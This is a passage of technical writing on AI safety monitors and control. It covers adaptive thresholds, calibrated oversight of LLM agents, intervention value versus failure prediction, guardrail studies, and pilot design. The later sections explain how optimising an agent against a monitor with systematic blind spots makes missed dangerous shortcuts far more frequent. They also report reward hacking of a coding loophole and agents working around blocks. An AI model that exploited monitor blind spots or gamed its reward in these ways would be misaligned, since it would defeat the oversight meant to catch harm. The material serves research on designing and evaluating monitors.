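When conditions change during use, a threshold based on old runs may no longer fit. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust it after every step. Their method, ACoFi, uses a critic $\hat Q$ whose high values mean safety. After each action, the monitor looks at the new camera image, recomputes the value that $\hat Q$ should have had, and records how far $\hat Q$ was above it. The margin $q_t$ is the $(1-a_t)$-quantile of all the errors so far, so a smaller $a_t$ means a larger margin. The update is

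$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$, an error above the margin lowers $a_t$ by 0.04, and any other step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five exceeds the margin. If $a_t$ gets close to 0, the margin becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over. Otherwise the agent's action goes ahead if $\hat Q$ exceeds the margin plus a small allowance.

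In the long run, the error exceeds the margin on at most a share $\alpha$ of steps. After 1,000 steps with these settings and $a_1=0.2$, the share can be at most 1.7 percentage points above $\alpha$. This result does not require exchangeability. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee because it allows errors larger than the margin on a fifth of all steps, even consecutively. The error is also measured against the critic's own later estimates, so the guarantee applies to true safety only as far as the learned values are right. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, a similar comparison failed to detect the problem.

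The first test used a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. Huriot and colleagues counted the steps on which the critic's value fell to 0.1 or below. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

| Conditions | Fixed threshold: low-value steps | Backup steps | ACoFi: low-value steps | Backup steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 22.3 |
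| Variable speed | 3.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| Variable steering | 4.8 | 18.4 | 1.7 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 18.2 | 2.4 | 25.7 |

ACoFi was safer by this measure, but it also used the backup policy more often, so a stricter fixed threshold might have been just as safe. A harder task with movable obstacles gives better evidence for adapting the threshold. With $\alpha=0.4$, ACoFi had 44 low-value steps per 1,000, compared with 140 for the fixed threshold, even though ACoFi used the backup slightly less (416 steps against 435). It also reached slightly more goals (1.32 against 1.16).

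With either monitor, the agent reached considerably fewer goals in that task than the 5.92 it reached without one. Because the critic itself determines which steps count as low-value, the results show that ACoFi kept the critic's estimates high, but not how many collisions it prevented.

### Controlling the average loss

Calibrated Collective Oversight, the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjusts the weight of the overseers' objections in a similar way. As described earlier, the agent takes the action with the highest utility minus $\lambda$ times a penalty. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a safe baseline action. After each step, the method observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates

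$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.095, and a safe step lowers it by 0.005.

The bound on the average loss follows from adding up the updates. The total loss up to step $t$ is $\alpha(t+1)+(\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_0)/\eta$. If every action other than the baseline has some penalty, there is a level $\bar\lambda$ above which the agent always chooses the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so $\lambda$ then falls again and never exceeds $\bar\lambda+\eta$. Therefore

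$$\text{average loss}\ \le\ \alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

If $\bar\lambda=1$ and $\lambda_0=0$, the bound is about 16% after 100 steps and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary chose.

Errors in the overseers' scores make the method more cautious. If the errors are at most $\sigma$ when added up over all overseers, the penalty for any action changes by at most $2\sigma$, because each overseer scores both the action and the baseline. The safe weight $B/\kappa$ from earlier (the largest gain in utility over the baseline, divided by the smallest penalty for a harmful action) then becomes

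$$\lambda=\frac{B}{\kappa^*-2\sigma}$$

where $\kappa^*$ is the smallest penalty that error-free overseers would give a harmful action. The formula applies only if $\kappa^*>2\sigma$. For example, take five overseers who score actions from 0 to 10, with $B=6$ and $\kappa^*=12$. Without errors, $\lambda=0.5$ is enough. If each overseer can be wrong by one point, $\lambda$ has to be 3, and at 1.2 points the result no longer guarantees that any weight is enough.

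The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it on matters such as honesty and fairness. The loss counted only violations the player could have avoided. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
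|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed near or below the targets. A target of 15% reduced reward only slightly in the first game, but by about a fifth in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and judged which actions were violations, so the controller received a label immediately after every step.

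### When an average is not enough

Outside such games, someone has to notice a violation before the controller can respond to it. A delay of at most $D$ steps adds only $D/(t+1)$ to the bound. Random mistakes in the reported losses average out over time, but systematic mistakes do not. If the judge overlooks 30% of violations, the controller keeps the *reported* rate at 5%, but the true rate settles at about 7%. If nobody detects a certain kind of harm, the controller treats it as safe and keeps lowering $\lambda$.

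A limit of 5% on the average also permits 500 violations in 10,000 steps, and they need not be spread evenly. If an agent causes no harm for 10,000 steps, $\lambda$ falls by 50 at the settings above. If conditions then change, more than 500 violations in a row could occur before $\lambda$ returns to its starting value, and the average would still be within the bound. A negative $\lambda$ also rewards the agent for actions that the overseers object to. Builders can prevent this by never letting $\lambda$ fall below zero. The same derivation then limits the violations in *any* stretch of steps to 5% of its length plus $\bar\lambda/\eta+1$, which is 11 in this example.

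Choosing a smaller $\alpha$ doesn't solve the problem for catastrophes. Even with $\alpha=0$, the bound allows 11 violations while $\lambda$ rises from 0 to its safe level. The builder could start $\lambda$ at the safe level, but would have to know that level in advance, and with $\alpha=0$ the agent might then never leave the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes the method as poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommends separate monitoring of individual actions in those cases.

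Adaptive thresholds suit harm that is frequent, minor and quickly visible, such as a robot brushing against a soft obstacle. For harm that must not happen even once, the builder has to set a strict threshold before deployment and accept the false alarms. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave automatic review or run the command by hand.

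## Checking that stepping in does more good than harm

The rule of stepping in when estimated danger exceeds $c/L$ assumes that an intervention always prevents the harm and does none of its own. But a human who takes over may be too late, and a warning can make an agent abandon a correct plan. An accurate danger estimate doesn't show either problem, because it predicts only what happens if the agent continues.

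### Two situations with the same risk

Intervention value is the expected outcome if the monitor steps in, minus the expected outcome if it does not:

$$\tau(h)=Q_{\text{step in}}(h)-Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the run so far, and each $Q$ is an expected utility that includes any loss from the intervention itself. Stepping in is better than continuing only if $\tau(h)$ is positive.

*Calibration Is Not Control* illustrates this with two states that share a failure risk of 0.82. Suppose an agent in a simulated house has to bring someone a mug. In state A it is searching the wrong room, and in state B it has broken the only mug. The monitor can let it continue, hand the task to a stronger agent, or quit. Success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05. The chances of success after a handoff are invented.

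| State | Failure risk if the agent continues | Utility of continuing | Success after a handoff | Utility of a handoff | Intervention value of a handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong room | 0.82 | −0.64 | 90% | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| B: broken mug | 0.82 | −0.64 | 10% | −0.85 | −0.21 |

The best policy is to hand off in A and quit in B, which averages 0.375 if the two states are equally common. A monitor that measures only the risk has to take the same action in both, and its best option is to quit, which averages 0.

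Recalibration can't help here. Any strictly increasing correction, such as temperature scaling, has the same effect as moving the threshold on the original score, so the monitor still treats two states the same if both score 0.82.

### Training on what interventions achieve

To learn intervention values, a monitor needs data on the outcome of each choice, but an ordinary log records the outcome of only one. *Calibration Is Not Control* gets the missing outcomes by branching, which means replaying a run up to a chosen point, checking that every step matches the original, and then trying each option from there.

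They did this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with two small language models as agents. Handoffs went to the simulator's built-in planner. They measured regret, the utility of the best option at that point minus the utility of the option the monitor chose. All the monitors in this table used the same 26 inputs and the same type of prediction model, and all but the last used the same kind of two-threshold rule.

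| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Utility of a handoff minus utility of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether a handoff succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of a handoff | 0.094 |
| Both utilities, as separate predictions | 0.069 |

Changing only the training target from failure to handoff utility removed about four-fifths of the regret. Training on the difference between the utilities of handing off and continuing reduced regret less, probably because quitting was also an option. A handoff can be better than continuing but worse than quitting, so a monitor with all three options needs to predict both utilities separately.

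The failure scores contained some information, with an AUROC of 0.74. But when the score was above 0.7, a handoff was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed throughout the range. In a related test, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agents' own confidence scores from 46.3% to 0.6%, but regret stayed at 0.318.

A monitor trained this way depends on the response it was trained with. When the researchers weakened the planner so that it stopped after two or three steps, monitors with a single handoff target did worse on average than the failure predictor, and only the monitor with both predictions still did better.

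The online test used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 finishing the task after a handoff.

| Policy | Handoffs | Success | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never step in | 0% | 24.0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40.0% | −0.391 |
| Act on predicted failure | 48.0% | 37.3% | −0.146 |
| Act on predicted intervention outcomes | 35.0% | 45.0% | 0.020 |
| Quit every task at once | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |

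The monitor trained on intervention outcomes had more successes and fewer handoffs than the failure predictor. But its utility was barely higher than that of quitting every task, because a failure subtracts as much utility as a success adds. The two monitors also differed in their inputs and decision rules, so the online test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training target.

The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K (mathematics questions) it fell from 0.423 to 0.394, and on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) from 0.436 to 0.417, a change too small to distinguish from zero. For both sets of questions, intervening meant having the same model answer again. When the researchers replaced that second answer with one that was always correct, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127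 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. The small gain on GSM8K was probably due to a weak intervention, while on HotpotQA the failure score may already have contained most of the information the monitor needed.

Running both branches took about twice as long as running only the continuation. In a separate test with four options, running a quarter of the extra branches achieved 92% of the gain. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measures the effect of steering an agent at every step of a run, not only where a trigger fires. Branching only at alarms would miss the steps where the monitor did nothing but an intervention would have helped.

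### Recoveries and disruptions

A builder who can't replay runs can still compare whole tasks with and without the monitor. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small language model that predicted whether an agent would fail. If the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning.

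A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone but completes with the monitor. A disruption is the reverse. Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without the monitor, $r$ the share of those failures that become recoveries, and $d$ the share of successes that become disruptions. The success rate is $1-p$ without the monitor and $pr+(1-p)(1-d)$ with it, so the change is

$$pr-(1-p)d$$

This is positive if $p(r+d)>d$, which gives the condition

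$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In one round of 100 HotpotQA questions, the agent Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own. With the monitor, it lost 11 of these and gained 7 of the other 42, so $r=7/42\approx0.17$ and $d=11/58\approx0.19$. At these rates, the monitor would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. The agent failed 42% of the time, and with the monitor it answered 54 questions correctly instead of 58.

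The failure predictor performed well, with an AUROC of 0.94 across three agents, but on HotpotQA its interventions reduced the agent MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. A second agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70.3% under the best of the four settings and lost up to 3.6 points under the others. Qwen-3-8B scored 57% without the monitor and at most 54% with it across the thresholds tried. Random interventions at the monitor's rate gave 49%, compared with 51% for the monitor at its usual threshold, so most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all.

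On HotpotQA, every disruption occurred in a run where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly almost at once. One agent was asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2* and had the answer immediately, but the monitor interrupted it. The agent then started searching, which led to more interruptions, and it never gave an answer. With the monitor, MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer to 46.1% of questions, up from 3.3%.

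Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps, but this may not suit every task. Qwen-3-8B completed 5.8% of ALFWorld tasks alone, 7.9% when its actions could be undone, and 4.3% when they could be undone only in later steps.

ALFWorld was also the setting for their pilot, which covered 50 tasks. They measured $p=0.89$, $r=0.12$ and $d=0.56$, so the monitor should help if the failure rate is above

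$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56}\approx0.82$$

The predicted change is $0.89\times0.12-0.11\times0.56\approx0.045$, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The measured gain was 4.7 points in the pilot and 2.8 points for the best setting in the full test of 202 tasks.

The pilot's result was in the right direction, but the evidence was weak. Its figures are consistent with 150 runs (three for each task), with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. If the monitor made no difference, a split at least that favourable would occur about 11% of the time. The estimate of $d$ would rest on only 16 successful runs, with a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.80.

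(Vasudev and colleagues also print pooled rates for each agent, but the counts behind them imply a net gain for GLM-4.7, whose success rate did not rise in the tests they pool. Builders shouldn't reuse those rates.)

Even if it had predicted perfectly which HotpotQA runs would fail, the system that undoes actions would have gained only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and keeping the better result could have added up to 11 points. This works for question answering, but not when the first run does something that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

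### How the response changes the value of an alarm

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured which robot failures could still have been prevented. The researchers saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm every 8 or 10 steps. From each saved state, they ran the robot many times, either letting it carry on or first making it perform a fixed recovery movement (pause, release the object in some cases, pull back). They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of its chance of success was at least 50%.

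Of 66 failed attempts by one robot policy, only 14 contained a recoverable state if the robot carried on as before. That number rose to 34 when the recovery movement was also available, and the last recoverable state typically came later, at step 64 of 220 instead of step 44. So whether a state is recoverable depends on which interventions the monitor can use. But for a weakened version of the policy, adding the same movement reduced the number of attempts with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 out of 51.

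They also worked out when an alarm is worth acting on if the only response is to stop and start again. An unnecessary reset wastes an attempt that would have succeeded, while a correct one saves the rest of a doomed attempt. The two balance at a false-alarm rate of

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{D\,k\,(T-t)}{R+C}$$

Here $p$ is the failure rate, $D$ the share of failures the monitor detects, $k$ the cost per step, $T$ the length of a failed attempt, and $t$ the time of the alarm. $R$ is the cost of an unnecessary reset minus the steps it saves, and $C$ is the expected cost of completing the task from a new start.

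Gains and losses are measured in resets, and a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a reset. The main test had about 16 failures for every 100 successes. Stopping a doomed attempt at its first step saves only 0.23 resets, while a false alarm loses about 1.24. Even a detector that catches every failure at the first step therefore breaks even when it raises false alarms on about $0.16\times0.23/1.24\approx3\%$ of the attempts that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report break-even rates of 2.8% to 3.3% for this robot policy and 2.0% to 2.4% for another, depending on when the false alarms occur.

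Real monitors are slower. One that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress detected 88% of the first policy's failures, but not until step 133 on average. The researchers had set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Its break-even rate was only 1.0%, so following its alarms was worse than ignoring them.

Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five standard measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 combinations was clearly better than never intervening when measured by cost. These measures were favourable partly because every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so an attempt's length alone perfectly separated failures from successes. On early steps alone, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64.

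Triggering the recovery movement instead of a reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but this was not enough to show a benefit in the two main tests. One monitor did reduce costs under the reset rule when used with a weakened policy that failed 34% of the time.

### Effects on safety violations

The studies above count failed tasks. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also measured safety violations. Its monitor is a language model that predicts the consequences of a proposed action. In one version, the agent could ask for a prediction but was free to ignore it. In another, the monitor checked each eligible action and blocked any it rated too risky, and the agent had to propose something else.

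The table compares results with blocking to results with no predictions. Office tasks have scores from 0 to 100 for following access rules and for completing the task. For household tasks, the table shows the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe.

| Agent | Office safety: alone | With blocking | Office completion: alone | With blocking | Safe household runs: alone | With blocking |
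|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents safer on office tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but it increased the share of safe and successful household runs for only one agent. It also used about six times as many tokens on office tasks. Optional predictions made two of the four agents slightly less safe on office tasks.

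The predictions themselves were weak beyond the next action. For several models, the share of risky actions they recognised dropped sharply at longer horizons, while overall accuracy hardly changed because most actions were harmless. (Zhao and colleagues show these results only in charts.)

The researchers then corrupted the predictions to test whether their content mattered. When they replaced the monitor's explanation with unrelated text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The monitor's risk verdict stayed the same in this test, so the result is better evidence about the explanations than about the predictions. When they also reversed the verdicts, the safety score was 90.1 and the completion score was 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score means little without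 the completion score.

One household run shows how a correct warning can still fail. The agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The monitor blocked this and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator had no action for doing so. When the agent proposed pouring again, the monitor rated the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and allowed the action, although the hazard had not changed.

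What the agent does after a block therefore matters as much as the block itself. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) makes the same point about authorised actions, and follows each run to its end to see whether the user still gets the result they allowed. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two guards for tool-using agents. After blocks by one guard, 91.7% of runs still ended in the correct safe state, and that guard never permanently refused an authorised action in a benign run. The other guard permanently refused authorised actions in 101 benign runs, and 100 of those runs failed. In the tests of *AgentGuard* (2026), which adds learned guardrails to a coding agent, 55 of 300 runs lost harmless work. According to the paper, the main remaining problem is that agents give up after a guardrail fires.

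### Comparing monitors by the decisions they lead to

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) turns this into a general test. Before comparing monitors, the tester specifies what they must estimate, what information they may use, which actions are available, what rule turns estimates into actions, how much loss each error causes, and under what conditions the monitors will be used. The tester then runs every monitor on the same cases under the same rule and reports the resulting loss separately from accuracy.

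In one test, an assistant received requests to read, change or delete files, half of them outside its permissions. The system could block the riskiest 10% and send the next 10% for review. One monitor separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000) and had an average loss of 3.33, compared with a best possible loss of 1.74. When Erramilli multiplied the monitor's score by the severity of the request, the AUROC fell to 0.954, but the loss also fell, to 2.16. There were more forbidden requests than the system could stop, and the new score ranked forbidden deletions above forbidden reads.

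The test also includes doing nothing. One experiment involved switching off parts of a small language model to produce an effect of a chosen size. For the smallest of three sizes, one method's loss was 29% lower than a rival's but 46% higher than if the model had been left alone. Comparing only the two methods would not have shown that doing nothing was better.

### When a miss is irreversible

The condition $p>d/(r+d)$ treats one recovery as worth one disruption. That is reasonable when both are answers to quiz questions, but not when a recovery means that a password stays secret and a disruption means that somebody has to restart a task. Let a violation cost $L$ and a disrupted task cost $c$, and let $p$ now be the share of runs that would end in a violation. Stepping in then pays if

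$$p\,r\,L>(1-p)\,d\,c$$

Suppose one run in 1,000 would end in a violation without the monitor, and the monitor prevents 90% of these violations but ruins 5% of the other runs. If a violation were only as bad as a ruined run, the monitor would be worth using only if more than 5% of runs would end in violations. At the original rate of one in 1,000, it is worth using if a violation is at least 56 times as bad as a ruined run.

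The conclusion in *RESCUE* is just as sensitive to how much harm failures do. The failures it studies waste time but break nothing. Suppose each failure also causes damage, and that stopping at the alarm prevents it. If we add this damage to the formula, both as a loss that stopping avoids and as part of the loss from starting again, damage worth 0.6 resets raises the progress monitor's break-even rate from 1.0% to about 7.2%, almost exactly its real false-alarm rate. With damage worth 10 resets, the break-even rate is about 50%. The finding that a monitor must raise very few false alarms to be worthwhile therefore doesn't carry over to failures that do a lot of damage.

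The distinction between risk and intervention value also matters less if the intervention always works. In the test with guaranteed correct answers, stepping in was worth 0.9 and continuing was worth $1-1.5p$, so the best rule depended only on the failure risk $p$ and was to step in whenever $p>1/15$. Blocking a command before it publishes a password comes close to this case, as long as the agent doesn't find another way to publish it. For such actions, danger is the right thing to predict, and the main difficulty is estimating small probabilities accurately.

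Some interventions can themselves cause irreversible harm. A car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash, and an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. In these cases $L$ belongs on both sides of the inequality, the original condition applies again, and the quality of the backup policy limits what any monitor can achieve.

When an action's harm is permanent, an intervention has value only before the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether an agent can undo them exactly, compensate for them, or do neither. Once an action of the last kind has run, even a better planner or model can't remove its effect. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a gate that sorts proposed actions into five classes of reversibility and by default asks for approval in three of them. Deleting a public message, for example, may not fully undo it, because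 everyone who read it may still know what it said. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and more independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

### A pilot before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. A pilot of that size can reveal a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, but it is too small to measure how often a violation occurs if the rate is about once in 10,000 runs. A pilot for a safety monitor therefore needs ordinary tasks, to measure how much the monitor disrupts normal work, and planted dangers, to measure how often it prevents harm.

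1. Write down the threshold, the exact response to an alarm, and the cost of a lost task, an intervention and a violation. Fix these before looking at any results.
2. Collect about 100 ordinary tasks from real use and at least 50 independent tasks that tempt the agent into a violation. Run everything in a copy of the environment that can be reset, without real passwords or customers.
3. Run each task twice without the monitor and once with it, from the same starting point. The two unmonitored runs show how often the outcome changes by chance. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would show many "recoveries" and "disruptions" even with a monitor that did nothing.
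4. Follow every run to its end. Record whether the agent completed the task, whether a violation occurred, and whether the agent found a safe route, gave up or worked around each block.
5. Calculate $p$, $r$ and $d$ for the ordinary tasks, using one of the unmonitored runs as the baseline, and the number of violations with and without the monitor for the planted ones. Do this separately for each kind of action that could do serious damage.
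6. Compare the total cost with never intervening, with always using the backup, and with random interventions at the same rate. Beating random interventions is not enough. In *RESCUE*, a monitor with its score deliberately reversed managed that.
7. If the environment allows it, restore a sample of states, both at alarms and at random steps, and run each available response from there. If states with similar danger estimates need different responses, train the monitor on these outcomes.

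Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks without the monitor. With the monitor, it fails 6 of those 80 but completes 2 of the 20 it had failed. The net loss is 4 tasks in 100, with a 95% range from a loss of about 9.5 to a gain of about 1.5. Narrowing that range to 2 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 800 tasks. Suppose also that, of 60 tasks with a planted danger, 45 end in a violation without the monitor and 9 with it.

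If one real task in 1,000 contains such a danger, then over 100,000 tasks the monitor prevents about 60 violations and loses about 4,000 tasks. The monitor is worth using if a violation is more than 67 times as bad as a lost task, or about 160 times if the true loss is at the high end of the range. A builder worried about leaked passwords would probably switch it on, but one worried about badly formatted files would not, and should look for a gentler response to the same alarms. Both have to repeat the pilot after replacing the agent, because the same failure predictor barely harmed GLM-4.7 but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's performance by 26 points.

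## What happens when the agent is optimised against the monitor's score

A pilot tests the monitor on the current agent, but developers often keep training the agent afterwards. If the monitor's scores help determine which actions earn reward, its errors affect what the agent learns. A dangerous action earns nothing when the monitor blocks it, but one that the monitor wrongly passes may earn more than the safe alternative, in which case training makes it more frequent.

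Suppose an agent takes a safe route 90% of the time and a dangerous shortcut 10% of the time. The monitor recognises 99% of the shortcuts and always misses the same few variants, which make up the other 1%. The safe route earns a reward of 1, a blocked shortcut 0, and a shortcut that passes 2. A common idealisation of training reweights the agent's original probabilities $\pi_0$ according to the reward $r$:

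$$\pi_\lambda(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,e^{\lambda r(a)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the optimisation. No other policy earns more reward at the same KL divergence from the original agent. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

| $\lambda$ | Safe route | Blocked shortcuts | Shortcuts that pass | Monitor's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
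| 2 | 97.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 0.06% | 14.1% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 0% | 96.1% | 100% |

The monitor is the same in every row. At $\lambda=2$, eight times as many dangerous actions get through, yet the monitor's log would look better because interventions have fallen by 85%.

This can happen without the agent knowing about the monitor or intending anything, but a missed shortcut has to earn more reward than the safe route. If both earned 1, missed shortcuts would never exceed about 0.11% of actions. The monitor's errors also have to be systematic. If it missed each shortcut at random 1% of the time, every shortcut would earn 0.02 on average, and training would suppress them all.

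In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic monitor errors. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on coding tasks with a loophole that let it earn reward without doing the intended task, which is known as reward hacking. They penalised answers that a monitor flagged for using the loophole. Some monitors were real classifiers, and others were simulated by flipping some of the true labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

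An answer that used the loophole earned 3.5, minus a penalty of 3 if the monitor flagged it. If the monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, such an answer earns $0.1\times3.5+0.9\times0.5=0.8$ on average, less than the 1.25 or so that an honest attempt earns even after wrongful penalties. But if a real monitor always overlooks one kind of hack, that kind earns the full 3.5.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

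Optimisation doesn't require training. In best-of-$n$ selection, a system generates $n$ candidates and uses the one with the best score.

Let each candidate's score be its true quality (for a monitor, its safety) plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of this is real:

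$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}]=\text{score}\times\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(error)}}$$

where both scores and quality count from the average. With equal variances, half of the winner's 3.5 is quality and half is error. Anyone who tested the score on randomly chosen candidates would have found an average error of zero. This is the same effect as minimisation bias in a critic's training, but now it distorts the final choice.

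Selection is still worthwhile here. The highest-scoring of 10,000 has a true quality of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the highest-scoring of 100, although its score overstates its quality by 2.7.

This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and their size exceeds any $x\ge1$ with probability $1/x^2$. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then typically scores about 8.6, but its expected true quality is less than 0.4. The highest-scoring of 10,000 typically scores about 85, but its expected true quality is only about 0.04, so the larger search gives a worse result, hardly better than a random candidate.

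Developers often try to prevent this with a penalty on KL divergence, which keeps the agent close to its original behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the penalty works if the errors have light tails. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the original model. In the example above, an agent could move a thousandth of its probability to outputs with errors above one million. Its average score would rise by about 2,000 with no gain in quality, at a KL divergence of 0.02, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100 selection.

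Kwa and colleagues measured reward models that seemed to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not. A danger estimate that is a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so heavy tails are mainly a problem for monitors that also estimate how severe the harm would be.

### How far developers can optimise against a reward model

The 2022 study by Gao and colleagues was the first to measure the effect carefully in language models. (Its first author is neither of the two Gaos named earlier.) A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. When the researchers optimised answers against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score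 followed

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. They chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any the proxy had learned from, which optimisation itself leads the agent to produce.

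Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) later looked for the point at which to stop increasing $n$. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, they prove that, under mild conditions, the true reward of the best of $n$ changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. If it rises and then falls, it therefore has a single peak.

In one of their tests, the proxy was exactly right except in the top 5% of its scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. A single answer had a 5% chance of falling in that range, but the highest-scoring of 50 candidates had a 92% chance. Their remedy, hedging, chooses among the candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\times\text{score}}$, and tunes $\lambda$. With about 50 or more candidates, hedging raised the true reward by about 10% compared with always taking the top score. It also stopped the decline in true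 reward with proxies trained on preference data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. But tuning $\lambda$ requires true scores for a sample of answers, and if the proxy is wrong throughout, the best setting is $\lambda=0$, which ignores the score.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a variant of best-of-$n$ that provably eliminates reward hacking as measured by win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons the chosen answer wins. This guarantee is of limited use for a monitor, because a disaster lowers the win rate no more than any other lost comparison.

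How much optimisation is safe depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the limit

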